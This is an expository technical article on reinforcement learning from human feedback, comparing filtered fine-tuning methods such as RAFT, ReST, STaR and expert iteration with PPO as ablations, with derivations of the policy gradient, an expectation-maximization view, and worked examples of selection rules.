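# Best-of-n distillation and expert iteration as ablations of reinforcement learning from human feedback

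## RLHF and the parts that can be removed from it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score well with that network. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the modern form of the method to work on Atari games in 2017. Researchers at several laboratories then applied it to early language tasks, including summarisation, and in 2022 OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from small changes in data collection.

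Reinforcement learning is the most complicated step of RLHF, and a family of simpler procedures omits it. These procedures sample responses from the language model, keep the ones that the scoring network rates highest, and train on them by ordinary supervised learning. They are collectively called filtered fine-tuning, and include versions such as rejection-sampling fine-tuning, RAFT, ReST, and expert iteration, which repeats the cycle with the newly trained model. A related method builds on best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Best-of-n distillation trains a model so that a single sample from it has the same distribution as the response best-of-n sampling would return.

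These methods all keep most of RLHF but leave out particular parts. This makes them useful as experiments on RLHF itself, apart from any use they have as substitutes that need less compute.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

The recipe begins with a pretrained language model, one that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Such a model defines a probability for every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens:

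$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In RLHF, the policy is the language model and an action is a whole response. Each episode consists of one prompt and one response, rather than a sequence of moves in a changing environment as in a video game.

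Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the three stages that became standard. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3 at three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors to produce the human data. In the first stage, the contractors wrote good responses, called demonstrations, to about 13,000 training prompts. Some prompts came from users of OpenAI's API, and the contractors wrote the others. The researchers then trained the model to raise $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each demonstration. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) yields a model that answers questions where the pretrained model might have just continued the text.

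In the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of the responses came from the supervised models from the first stage. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so ranking was an efficient way to collect comparisons.

To turn comparisons into scores, RLHF borrows the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of contests between two items. It gives each response a number $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

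$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary; Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

The *reward model* is a network that outputs $r(x,y)$. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a 6-billion-parameter language model by replacing its final layer with one that produces a single number. Training minimises

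$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the collected pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. In other words, it makes the human choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula.

In a cross-validation test, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four fifths of the labelers at a time. The models predicted the choices of those labelers with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of the remaining labelers with 69.6%. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A reward model is thus roughly as reliable as a second labeler, but it still makes enough errors for an optimiser to find responses that score well and that people would not like.

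### Training against the reward model

The third stage needs prompts but no further human labels. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts, let the policy write the responses, and let the reward model score them. The policy trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the supervised model from the first stage. The second term is a penalty for moving away from that starting point. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log-ratio is the *KL divergence*:

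$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they differ more. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. At a divergence of one nat, a response from the trained model is, on geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable under that model as under the old one. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much is subtracted from the reward per nat. The penalty exists because the reward model is a proxy whose scores are less trustworthy for responses far from those it was trained on.

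Maximising this objective raises a technical difficulty, because the expectation runs over text that the policy itself samples, and one cannot differentiate through the act of sampling. The *policy gradient* gets around it. Leaving the penalty aside, write the expected reward as a sum over responses, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$, differentiate each probability, and use the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. The result is again an expectation over samples:

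$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

So the procedure is to draw a response, compute the gradient that supervised fine-tuning on that response would use, and multiply it by the reward. The reward model only has to output a number. The formula holds for *on-policy samples*, meaning responses drawn from the current policy, $y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$. Responses from an older version of the model or from a fixed dataset follow a different distribution, so they give a biased estimate unless one corrects for the difference.

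Raw rewards make for a noisy gradient. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, and call what remains the *advantage*. With $G$ responses to the same prompt, a simple choice is the mean reward of the other $G-1$:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean reward of the other three from each gives advantages of 4/3, 0, 0 and −4/3. The update makes the best response more probable and the worst less probable, while the middle two contribute nothing. This baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because it does not depend on the response whose reward it is subtracted from.

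The push on the worst response is a *negative gradient*, an update that lowers the probability of a response judged bad. In the notation above, with learning rate $\eta$, it is the step

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad A < 0$$

Supervised learning on selected responses contains no such step. It can make a bad response rarer only indirectly, by making other responses more common.

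Several algorithms put the policy gradient into practice. Their definitions here follow Lambert.

REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient method, with a baseline. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser takes one gradient step using the scores before the policy generates new responses.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, typically takes several steps on each batch. It corrects for the growing mismatch between the current policy $\pi_\theta$ and the policy that generated the batch, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, by using the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$. PPO maximises $\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$, so a sample stops contributing once its probability has moved by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the desired direction. Another network, the value function,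 estimates the reward still to come at each token and provides the baseline.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping but removes the value function. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, then dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO is especially popular for training on reasoning problems.

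Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the human comparisons. It replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples.

PPO is complex and takes a lot of compute. Training involves four networks (the policy, a frozen copy of it, the reward model and the value function), all of which can be large language models. It would be useful to know how much this complexity improves the results.

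### What the gain could come from

On InstructGPT the gain was large. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter RLHF model to those of the supervised model of the same size 73.4% of the time, on prompts from customers whose data had played no part in training. (For this model Ouyang and colleagues also mixed some ordinary pretraining text into the third stage, to protect its scores on public benchmarks. They found that this made little difference to the labelers' preferences.)

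But the two models differ in several ways. The RLHF model benefited from rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, which the supervised model never trained on. Through the reward model, those rankings could also inform training on responses that no person had read. In the third stage, the RLHF model learns from its own writing, which changes as the model improves, whereas the supervised model imitated the contractors' writing. The third stage also lowers the probability of some responses. Any of these differences could account for much of the 73.4%, and the figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

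Machine learning researchers usually test whether a component matters with an *ablation*. They remove it from a working system, keep everything else as similar as possible, train again, and measure how much performance drops. If performance does not drop without the negative gradient, the gain in that setting did not depend on it. If half the gain disappears, the negative gradient contributed something that the remaining parts could not provide alone.

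Filtered fine-tuning is attractive as an ablation because it is already a working method and differs from PPO in a few identifiable places. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies fine-tuning methods by whether they sample from the current policy, reuse those samples for several updates, and apply a negative gradient. Its experiments vary such components separately. A comparison that starts from supervised fine-tuning is more useful if it also includes the reward model and separates training on the model's own samples from refreshing those samples as the model changes. It can omit sample reuse, since PPO and the filtered methods both do it.

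| Method | Reward model | Own samples | Refreshed samples | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | no | no | no | no |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | no | depends on the dataset | no | no |
| Filtered fine-tuning on one batch of samples | yes | yes | no | no |
| Expert iteration | yes | yes | yes, once per round | no |
| PPO | yes | yes | yes, every few updates | yes |

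Fine-tuning on preferred responses, the second row, treats the winner of each human comparison as a demonstration. Whether the model learns from its own samples depends on where the compared responses came from. It did in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a testbed in which commercial language models stand in for human annotators, because both responses in every pair came from the supervised model that was then trained further. It would not with a public dataset of comparisons between other models' responses. Either way, the method can use only the pairs that an annotator judged, whereas a reward model can pick the best of any number of new responses.

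Method names in this literature can be misleading. In expert iteration, strictly defined, each round samples from the model that the previous round produced. Dubois and colleagues describe one of their methods as expert iteration, but in their main comparison they sampled and fine-tuned only once, which puts it in the third row.

DPO has no row because it does not fit the progression. When run on a fixed dataset, it has no separate reward model and no refreshed samples, but it still pushes down the probability of the rejected response. This combination makes it useful for testing the negative gradient by itself.

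The bottom two rows also differ in ways the last column doesn't show. PPO weights each response by the size of its advantage, while simple filtering gives equal weight to every response it keeps. PPO also samples new responses far more often, and it normally includes an explicit KL penalty, which plain supervised learning on the filtered responses lacks. So when PPO beats expert iteration, the negative gradient is one of several possible causes.

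For a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a program with tests, a checker can replace the reward model. This is called a *verifiable reward*, and it uses no human comparisons. Much of the recent evidence on filtered fine-tuning comes from such tasks. Reinforcement learning on them is not strictly RLHF, and findings about negative gradients obtained with an answer checker may not apply to a reward model that agrees with people about 70% of the time.

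Researchers have disagreed for some time about whether simpler methods can replace RLHF. Lambert recalls that in the year after ChatGPT appeared, "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase, and many companies doubted that they needed RLHF. His own view in 2026 is that reinforcement learning keeps winning out over simpler alternatives, including filtered fine-tuning, though he concedes that the benefit is hard to quantify. Tajwar and colleagues found that the published results conflict. Some studies found online reinforcement learning important, while others found purely supervised methods sufficient. Given the same reward model and prompts, how close do the reduced methods come to full RLHF? Where a gap remains, what does it show about the parts they leave out?

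## How filtered fine-tuning works

Every version of filtered fine-tuning runs the same loop. It starts from a policy $\pi_{\theta_0}$, usually a supervised model, and round $k$ goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample $n$ responses to each from $\pi_{\theta_k}$.
2. Score each response with a reward model or a checker.
3. Use the scores to select a set $\mathcal{S}_k$ of prompt-response pairs, and discard the rest.
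4. Fine-tune on the selected pairs as if they were demonstrations, by maximising $\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{S}_k} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.
5. Use the resulting policy $\pi_{\theta_{k+1}}$ for the next round, or stop.

Step 1 needs varied responses, because $n$ identical ones would leave nothing to choose between. Researchers control the variety with the sampling temperature, which divides the network's raw next-token scores before they are turned into probabilities. A temperature of 1 samples from the policy as trained, and lower values favour the likelier tokens. Several of the methods below use 0.7 or 0.8, so their samples come from a slightly sharpened version of the policy.

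Sampling and training happen at separate times, which keeps the engineering simple. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) notes that its method can load one model at a time, while PPO needs all of its networks in memory at once.

### Expert iteration and tree search

The loop comes from game playing. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for Hex, a board game in which two players place stones and try to connect opposite edges. The *expert* was Monte Carlo tree search, a program that chooses a move by simulating thousands of continuations and spending more simulations on moves that have done well so far. The *apprentice* was a neural network that chooses a move without looking ahead.

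In each round the apprentice plays against itself to produce board positions, the search finds a strong move in each position, and the apprentice trains to imitate the search. The new apprentice then guides the next search towards promising moves, which improves the search too. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without the network. In a direct comparison, expert iteration learned stronger play faster than REINFORCE.

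For language models, the usual expert is best-of-$n$ sampling. It outperforms the policy because a scorer chooses among $n$ attempts, but generating and scoring them also makes it slower. It is a weaker kind of expert than tree search because it can only select from responses the policy has already written, while tree search can find strong sequences of moves far from what the apprentice would play. If all $n$ responses to a prompt are bad, the prompt adds either nothing or a bad example to the training data, depending on the selection rule.

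The filter also discards information that a search can provide. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the search's chosen move and another on the share of simulations that went to each move. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the one trained on the shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. It had learned which mistakes were most serious. Filtered fine-tuning is closer to training on the chosen move, since it either trains on a response or discards it.

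### Filtering by correct answers

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to step-by-step reasoning. They prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for each problem in a dataset. They kept the responses with correct answers, fine-tuned on them, and used the new model to generate the next round's data. The reward is verifiable but covers only the final answer, so the method assumes that reasoning that ends in a correct answer is better than reasoning that does not.

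STaR differs from the general loop in two ways. First, it uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so it generates only one response per problem. Second, each round fine-tunes the original pretrained model, using the previous round's model only to generate training data. Zelikman and colleagues restart from the original model to avoid overfitting.

A problem that the model gets wrong adds no training data, so improvement stops once the model fails to solve anything new. STaR can get past this by showing the model the correct answer as a hint and asking for reasoning that leads to it, which Zelikman and colleagues call *rationalization*. They remove the hint before training, so the example looks as though the model solved the problem unaided. On addition of numbers with up to five digits, accuracy rose especially quickly with hints and reached 89.5% after 16 rounds.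 A baseline trained on 10,000 examples without written reasoning reached 76.3%.

Hints complicate the use of STaR as an ablation. A response generated with the answer in the prompt is not a sample from the policy on the original prompt, so a gain from hints does not come from the model's own samples in the usual sense. The reasoning may also be flawed. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports that rationalization, as this use of hints is called, produced substantially more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning in preliminary experiments.

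Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, ran the loop only once and called this rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). They first fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the human solutions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each fine-tuned model then wrote 100 solutions to every training problem. They removed solutions with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic, kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, and added these to the human solutions. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model on the combined set. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the test problems rose from 35.9% to 41.7%.

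In "rejection fine-tuning", the samples sometimes come from a different model than the one being trained. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes the method as filtering the output of a teacher model such as GPT-4. Results from that procedure combine the effect of filtering with the effect of copying a stronger model.

### Filtering by a reward model

RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, is the simplest version that uses a learned reward model. For each prompt in a batch, it samples $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. It then fine-tunes the current model on the responses it kept, and repeats the process until the reward stops rising. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), each round of a procedure of this kind sampled 32 responses for each of 2,048 prompts and discarded 97% of the 65,536 samples.

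RAFT has no KL penalty by default, but Dong and colleagues offer an optional one, which subtracts the penalty term of the RLHF objective from each response's reward before ranking. A response then ranks lower if it is much more probable under the current policy than under the starting model. The training step stays the same.

ReST reuses each batch of samples for several rounds of fine-tuning. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) divides the loop into two kinds of step. A *Grow* step samples many responses from the current policy, scores them with a learned reward model, and adds them to the original training data. An *Improve* step fine-tunes the policy on the part of this dataset that scores above a threshold $\tau$. Several Improve steps follow each Grow step, with rising thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \dots$, and each continues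 from the policy that the previous one produced. The filtered dataset shrinks as the threshold rises, so ReST lowers the learning rate at each Improve step to limit overfitting.

"Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling" tested the method on machine translation, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1 and filter thresholds such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. On a German-to-English benchmark, it sampled 100 translations of each sentence. The supervised model's average reward was 70.9 out of 100. Training on the enlarged dataset without a filter raised this only to 71.9, while four filtered Improve steps raised it to 77.8, so filtering mattered much more than the extra self-generated text.

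Reusing samples saves compute, but the samples become stale as the policy changes. At the fourth Improve step, the training data still come from an earlier version of the policy, the one that ran the last Grow step. In Gulcehre and colleagues' terms, RAFT is ReST with one Improve step per Grow step.

### Filtering as expectation-maximization

Singh and colleagues showed that keeping the good responses and training the model to imitate them follows from expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting models with unobserved variables. They called their version ReST-EM and tested it on mathematics and programming problems, using checkers to judge the responses.

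Let $O$ be a variable that equals 1 when a response succeeds. With a checker, $p(O=1 \mid x,y)$ is simply the reward, 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. (With a graded reward it is proportional to some non-negative function of the reward that never decreases.) The quantity to maximise is the log-probability of success on a prompt:

$$\log p_\theta(O=1 \mid x) = \log \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, p(O=1 \mid x,y)$$

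The sum runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it directly. Take instead any other distribution over responses, $q(y \mid x)$, and multiply and divide by it inside the sum. Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, then gives a lower bound:

$$\log p_\theta(O=1 \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p(O=1 \mid x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(O=1 \mid x,y)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

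Call the right-hand side $L(\theta, q)$. Its distance from the true value is itself a KL divergence:

$$\log p_\theta(O=1 \mid x) - L(\theta,q) = D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, q^*_\theta), \qquad q^*_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{p(O=1 \mid x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(O=1 \mid x)}$$

EM raises the bound by adjusting $q$ and $\theta$ in turn.

The E-step holds $\theta$ at its current value $\theta_k$ and sets $q$ to the best choice, $q^*_{\theta_k}$, which makes the bound exact. With a checker, $q^*_{\theta_k}$ is the policy's distribution restricted to correct responses and rescaled to sum to one. Sampling from the policy and discarding the wrong responses gives samples from $q^*_{\theta_k}$.

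The M-step holds $q$ fixed and updates $\theta$. Only the term $\mathbb{E}_q[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$ in the bound depends on $\theta$, and maximising it is supervised fine-tuning on the responses that passed the filter.

Putting the steps together gives

$$\log p_{\theta_{k+1}}(O=1 \mid x) \;\geq\; L(\theta_{k+1}, q^*_{\theta_k}) \;\geq\; L(\theta_k, q^*_{\theta_k}) = \log p_{\theta_k}(O=1 \mid x)$$

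when $\theta_{k+1}$ maximises the bound for a single prompt. For many prompts the same inequality holds for the average. Imitating one's own successes therefore cannot lower the average log-probability of success on the training prompts, even though wrong responses play no part in the update.

The guarantee assumes unlimited samples and an exact M-step. Under those assumptions, a network flexible enough to match $q^*$ perfectly would solve every training prompt after one round, provided it had some chance of solving each prompt to begin with. In practice, a round has a few dozen samples per prompt and a short training run, so several rounds can help. The guarantee also covers only the training prompts. On APPS, a set of programming problems, Singh and colleagues saw test performance fall in the second round while training performance kept rising.

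Their algorithm also weights prompts differently from the exact derivation. The distribution $q^*$ divides by the prompt's success rate, so exact EM gives every prompt equal total weight. The practical objective, $\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta_k}}[r(x,y) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, omits that division, so a problem the model solves 80% of the time supplies eight times as many training examples as one it solves 10% of the time. Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions per mathematics problem and kept at most 10 correct ones, which reduces the ratio between these two problems to about three.

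ReST fits the same framework if a response counts as successful when its reward exceeds $\tau$. Each higher threshold makes the definition of success stricter. When the reward can only be 0 or 1, every threshold in between selects the same responses, so ReST-EM does not need repeated Improve steps.

### Which responses to keep

What the model learns depends on the selection rule, and published rules differ more than their shared name suggests. Suppose a model writes four responses to each of two problems. Problem A, the easier one, is to find how many pens are in 2 boxes if each box holds 3 red and 4 blue pens. Problem B is to find the original price of a coat that costs 40 euros after a 20% discount. The reward-model scores below are invented.

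| Response | Calculation | Correct | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 + 4 = 7, 2 × 7 = 14 | yes | 0.96 |
| A2 | same equations as A1, different wording | yes | 0.91 |
| A3 | 2 × 3 = 6, 2 × 4 = 8, 6 + 8 = 14 | yes | 0.84 |
| A4 | 2 × 4 = 8, 3 + 8 = 11 | no | 0.35 |
| B1 | 40 × 1.2 = 48 | no | 0.62 |
| B2 | 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 | yes | 0.48 |
| B3 | 40 + 20 = 60 | no | 0.30 |
| B4 | 40 × 0.8 = 32 | no | 0.12 |

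| Selection rule | Scorer | Responses kept |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score for each prompt (RAFT) | reward model | A1, B1 |
| Two highest scores overall | reward model | A1, A2 |
| Score above 0.8 (ReST, early Improve step) | reward model | A1, A2, A3 |
| Score above 0.9 (ReST, later Improve step) | reward model | A1, A2 |
| Top half for each prompt | reward model | A1, A2, B1, B2 |
| Above the midpoint between the prompt's mean and highest scores | reward model | A1, A2, B1 |
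| Every correct response, up to 10 per prompt (ReST-EM) | checker | A1, A2, A3, B2 |
| One correct response per distinct calculation (RFT) | checker | A1 or A2, A3, B2 |

Ranking all responses together, or applying one threshold to all of them, leaves problem B without any training data, so the model trains on what it can already do. Choosing the best response for each prompt keeps B in the training set, but here the reward model scores a wrong solution highest, and RAFT would train on it. Using a checker to test whether solutions are correct avoids this error.

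Ranking within each prompt has a theoretical justification when the scores come from a reward model. The Bradley-Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so the zero point of the scores can differ arbitrarily between prompts, and a score of 0.84 on A isn't necessarily comparable with 0.62 on B. Dong and colleagues cite this local character of reward models as a reason for treating prompts separately. The choice mattered less in translation, where Gulcehre and colleagues also filtered by percentile within each source sentence and got results generally similar to those with one global threshold. Gains levelled off once they kept only the top tenth.

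Keeping more responses per prompt gives the model more to learn from only if the responses differ. In the RFT experiments, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions per problem out of 100, but only 5.25 distinct ones. The 33-billion-parameter model produced 88.7 correct solutions, of which only 2.78 were distinct. RFT did not improve the larger model's accuracy (54.6% before, 54.5% after). Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety caused by overfitting the training problems. When they kept all the duplicates, accuracy was similar or slightly worse for most models, and training took much longer. They concluded that the number of distinct solutions predicts the benefit better than the total number does.

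A filter can also keep responses that scored well by luck. Gulcehre and colleagues warn that where outcomes involve chance, a threshold can favour risky behaviour that happened to succeed. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), which trains language models that cooperate to answer questions, deals with lucky guesses by changing the selection rule. It first looks for sequences of actions, such as searching and then answering, that reliably get good rewards, then picks the best response that follows such a sequence.

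### Restarting, continuing and the number of rounds

After the first round, RAFT and ReST continue training from the latest weights, while STaR and ReST-EM restart from the pretrained model each time and carry over only the improved data. Restarting limits how far the policy can drift, because weight changes don't accumulate across rounds. It therefore partly serves the purpose of the KL penalty in PPO. ReST limits drift by keeping the original human translations in the training mix.

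Singh and colleagues compared the two options on programming problems. Both performed similarly on APPS, the training task, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a benchmark they had not trained on. PPO continues from its latest weights, so a filtered method that restarts differs from PPO in one more respect, which a comparison of the two should take into account.

A method that restarts training each round can still reuse data from earlier rounds. The original expert iteration retrained its network on each round's moves alone, which wasted searches that had taken a lot of compute. A variant that pooled moves from all rounds did substantially better. For language models, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* combines continuous training with a restart. It runs the loop without restarting until the reward is stable, then fine-tunes the starting checkpoint on the best-of-32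 responses collected along the way.

Further rounds refresh the samples but also add data, so a fair test of fresh samples has to hold the amount of data fixed. Singh and colleagues attempted this on MATH, a set of competition problems, with PaLM 2-L, the largest Google model they used. One round with three times the usual number of solutions per problem gave 40.3% accuracy on the test problems, while two ordinary rounds gave 41.0% and three gave 41.9%. These results slightly favour fresh samples, but the researchers lacked the resources to repeat such runs and measure the variance. In another experiment, accuracy dipped slightly when they doubled the number of training problems from 2,000 to 4,000, which they said might be noise.

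Another reason to stop early is that a learned reward model's scores can rise when human ratings do not. A second Grow step in ReST raised the average reward on the German-to-English benchmark by 5.3 points, to 83.1, but human raters ranked the variants differently and scored a single Grow step highest. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the supervised model. They suggest retraining the reward model between Grow steps on new human judgements of the latest policy's output.

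### Place in current training recipes

Online reinforcement learning is the main method in the recipes published in 2025 and 2026. Lambert surveys open reports on reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, Magistral, Kimi 1.5 and INTELLECT-2, and the common techniques he lists are mostly adjustments to the reinforcement learning run, including altered clipping, length penalties and small rewards for correct formatting. He calls reinforcement learning a "load-bearing component of frontier model training". Filtered fine-tuning is still used alongside it, and *Don't lie to your friends* describes ReST as common in post-training. The two also combine easily. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used rejection sampling alone for its earlier chat versions and later added PPO on top. *ReST-RL* (2025), a research method, uses the filter to prepare for reinforcement learning. It keeps the opening parts of selected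 responses as starting points, has the current policy write new continuations, and trains on those with GRPO.

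## How the filtered update differs from a policy gradient

When a checker gives every response a reward of 0 or 1, filtered fine-tuning and the policy gradient can take exactly the same step. Suppose the policy writes $n$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a prompt $x$ and earns rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$. Let $S_i$ stand for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on response $y_i$. REINFORCE without a baseline moves the weights along

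$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i S_i$$

Wrong responses have a reward of 0 and drop out of the sum, and correct ones have a weight of 1. On every batch, the policy gradient therefore equals the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the correct responses, up to the constant $1/n$, which can be included in the learning rate.

Their average has a simple form. Let $p$ be the probability that a response to this prompt is correct. Then

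$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, p$$

Subtracting a constant baseline $b$ from every reward does not change the expected gradient. $\mathbb{E}[S]$ is the gradient of the total probability of all responses. That total is always 1, so $\mathbb{E}[S] = 0$ and $\mathbb{E}[(r-b)S] = \mathbb{E}[rS] = \nabla p$.

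With a baseline of $b = 1/2$, correct responses get a weight of +1/2 and wrong ones get −1/2. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) notes that REINFORCE commonly uses +1 and −1. This only doubles the step. With $b = 1$, correct responses get 0 and wrong ones get −1, so the update only pushes down wrong responses, but its average is still $\nabla p$.

So raising the probability of successes, lowering that of failures, and doing both all push the policy in the same average direction. If dropping the negative gradient makes a difference, the difference must come from something this calculation leaves out: the noise in finite batches, further steps on the same samples, the size of the rewards, or the weight of each prompt. The calculation also assumes that samples come from the current, unmodified policy, so methods that sample at a temperature of 0.7 depart from it slightly.

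### Where the freed probability goes

A small example shows how the two updates differ on a single batch. Suppose a policy can give only three responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The policy assigns each response a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with a softmax, $\pi_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient of $\log \pi_i$ is $1-\pi_i$ with respect to the response's own logit and $-\pi_j$ with respect to every other logit $z_j$.

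Let A be wrong and B and C correct, so $p = 0.4$. The table shows the effect of adding half this gradient after a sampled success or subtracting half of it after a sampled failure.

| Update | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Raise B | 0.460 | 0.441 | 0.099 |
| Raise C | 0.517 | 0.300 | 0.182 |
| Lower A | 0.520 | 0.369 | 0.111 |

Raising B moves 0.14 of probability from A to B. C gains nothing, although it is also correct. Lowering A frees 0.08, of which B gets 0.069 and C gets 0.011. B therefore gains about six times as much as C, although it was only three times as likely to begin with. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from an analysis of individual tokens: lowering the probability of wrong responses shifts it towards plausible alternatives that were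 already likely under the model.

This helps only if the favoured alternatives are good. If C were the only correct response, lowering A would give 86% of the freed probability to B, which is also wrong. A negative gradient can also concentrate probability. Suppose instead that A and B are correct and C is a rare mistake. Lowering C by the same step takes it from 0.100 to 0.052, but A rises to 0.663 while B falls to 0.285, so the most common answer becomes even more dominant.

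In the original case, the two updates must agree on average. Per unit of step size, raising B in the 30% of draws that produce it and C in the 10% that produce it changes the logits of A, B and C by an average of −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. Lowering A in the 60% of draws that produce it gives the same averages. But a batch of four draws has about a 66% chance of containing no C. In those batches, the filtered update barely changes C's probability, whereas lowering A gives C a small share of the probability A loses each time A appears. Many small steps average this difference out, but a few large ones may not.

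(A real language model does not have a separate logit for each whole response. Its responses share weights, so raising one correct solution can also raise others that resemble it. The example exaggerates how isolated C is.)

A baseline also changes how noisy the update is. Suppose $S$ has the same squared length $c$ for every response. One sample then contributes a mean squared length of $pc$ to the filtered update, and $p(1-p)c$ when the baseline is $p$. The baseline therefore reduces this quantity by a factor of ten on a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time, but by only a tenth on one it solves 10% of the time. By this estimate, filtering is inefficient mainly on easy prompts, where it raises the probability of each successful response and these updates largely cancel.

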